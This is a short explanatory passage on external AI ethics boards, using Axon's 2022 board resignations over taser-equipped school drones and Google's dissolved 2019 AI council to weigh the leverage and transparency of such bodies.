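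In 2022, most members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the company's plan for taser-equipped drones in schools. Axon paused the project in response, but it also lost a board that had worked with it for three years. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council that replaced the board gives feedback on a limited number of products, "through a racial equity and ethics lens". Members could use their strongest form of pressure, resignation, only once, and Axon then designed the next body.

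Axon had announced the drones, so the members who resigned could explain their objections in public, which embarrassed the company. The threat of resignation over a secret internal model would be useful only if the company had agreed in advance on what departing members could disclose, and to whom.

In 2019, Google appointed eight outsiders to an external AI council and planned four meetings for the year. After a dispute over who the members were, it dissolved the council before the first meeting. Google and the council never had a disagreement over a product, so the case doesn't show whether Google would have followed the council's advice.

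Employees could object to the board's members because Google had published their names. A developer that kept its board's membership secret would avoid such protests, but outsiders couldn't check whether the members had financial ties to the company.
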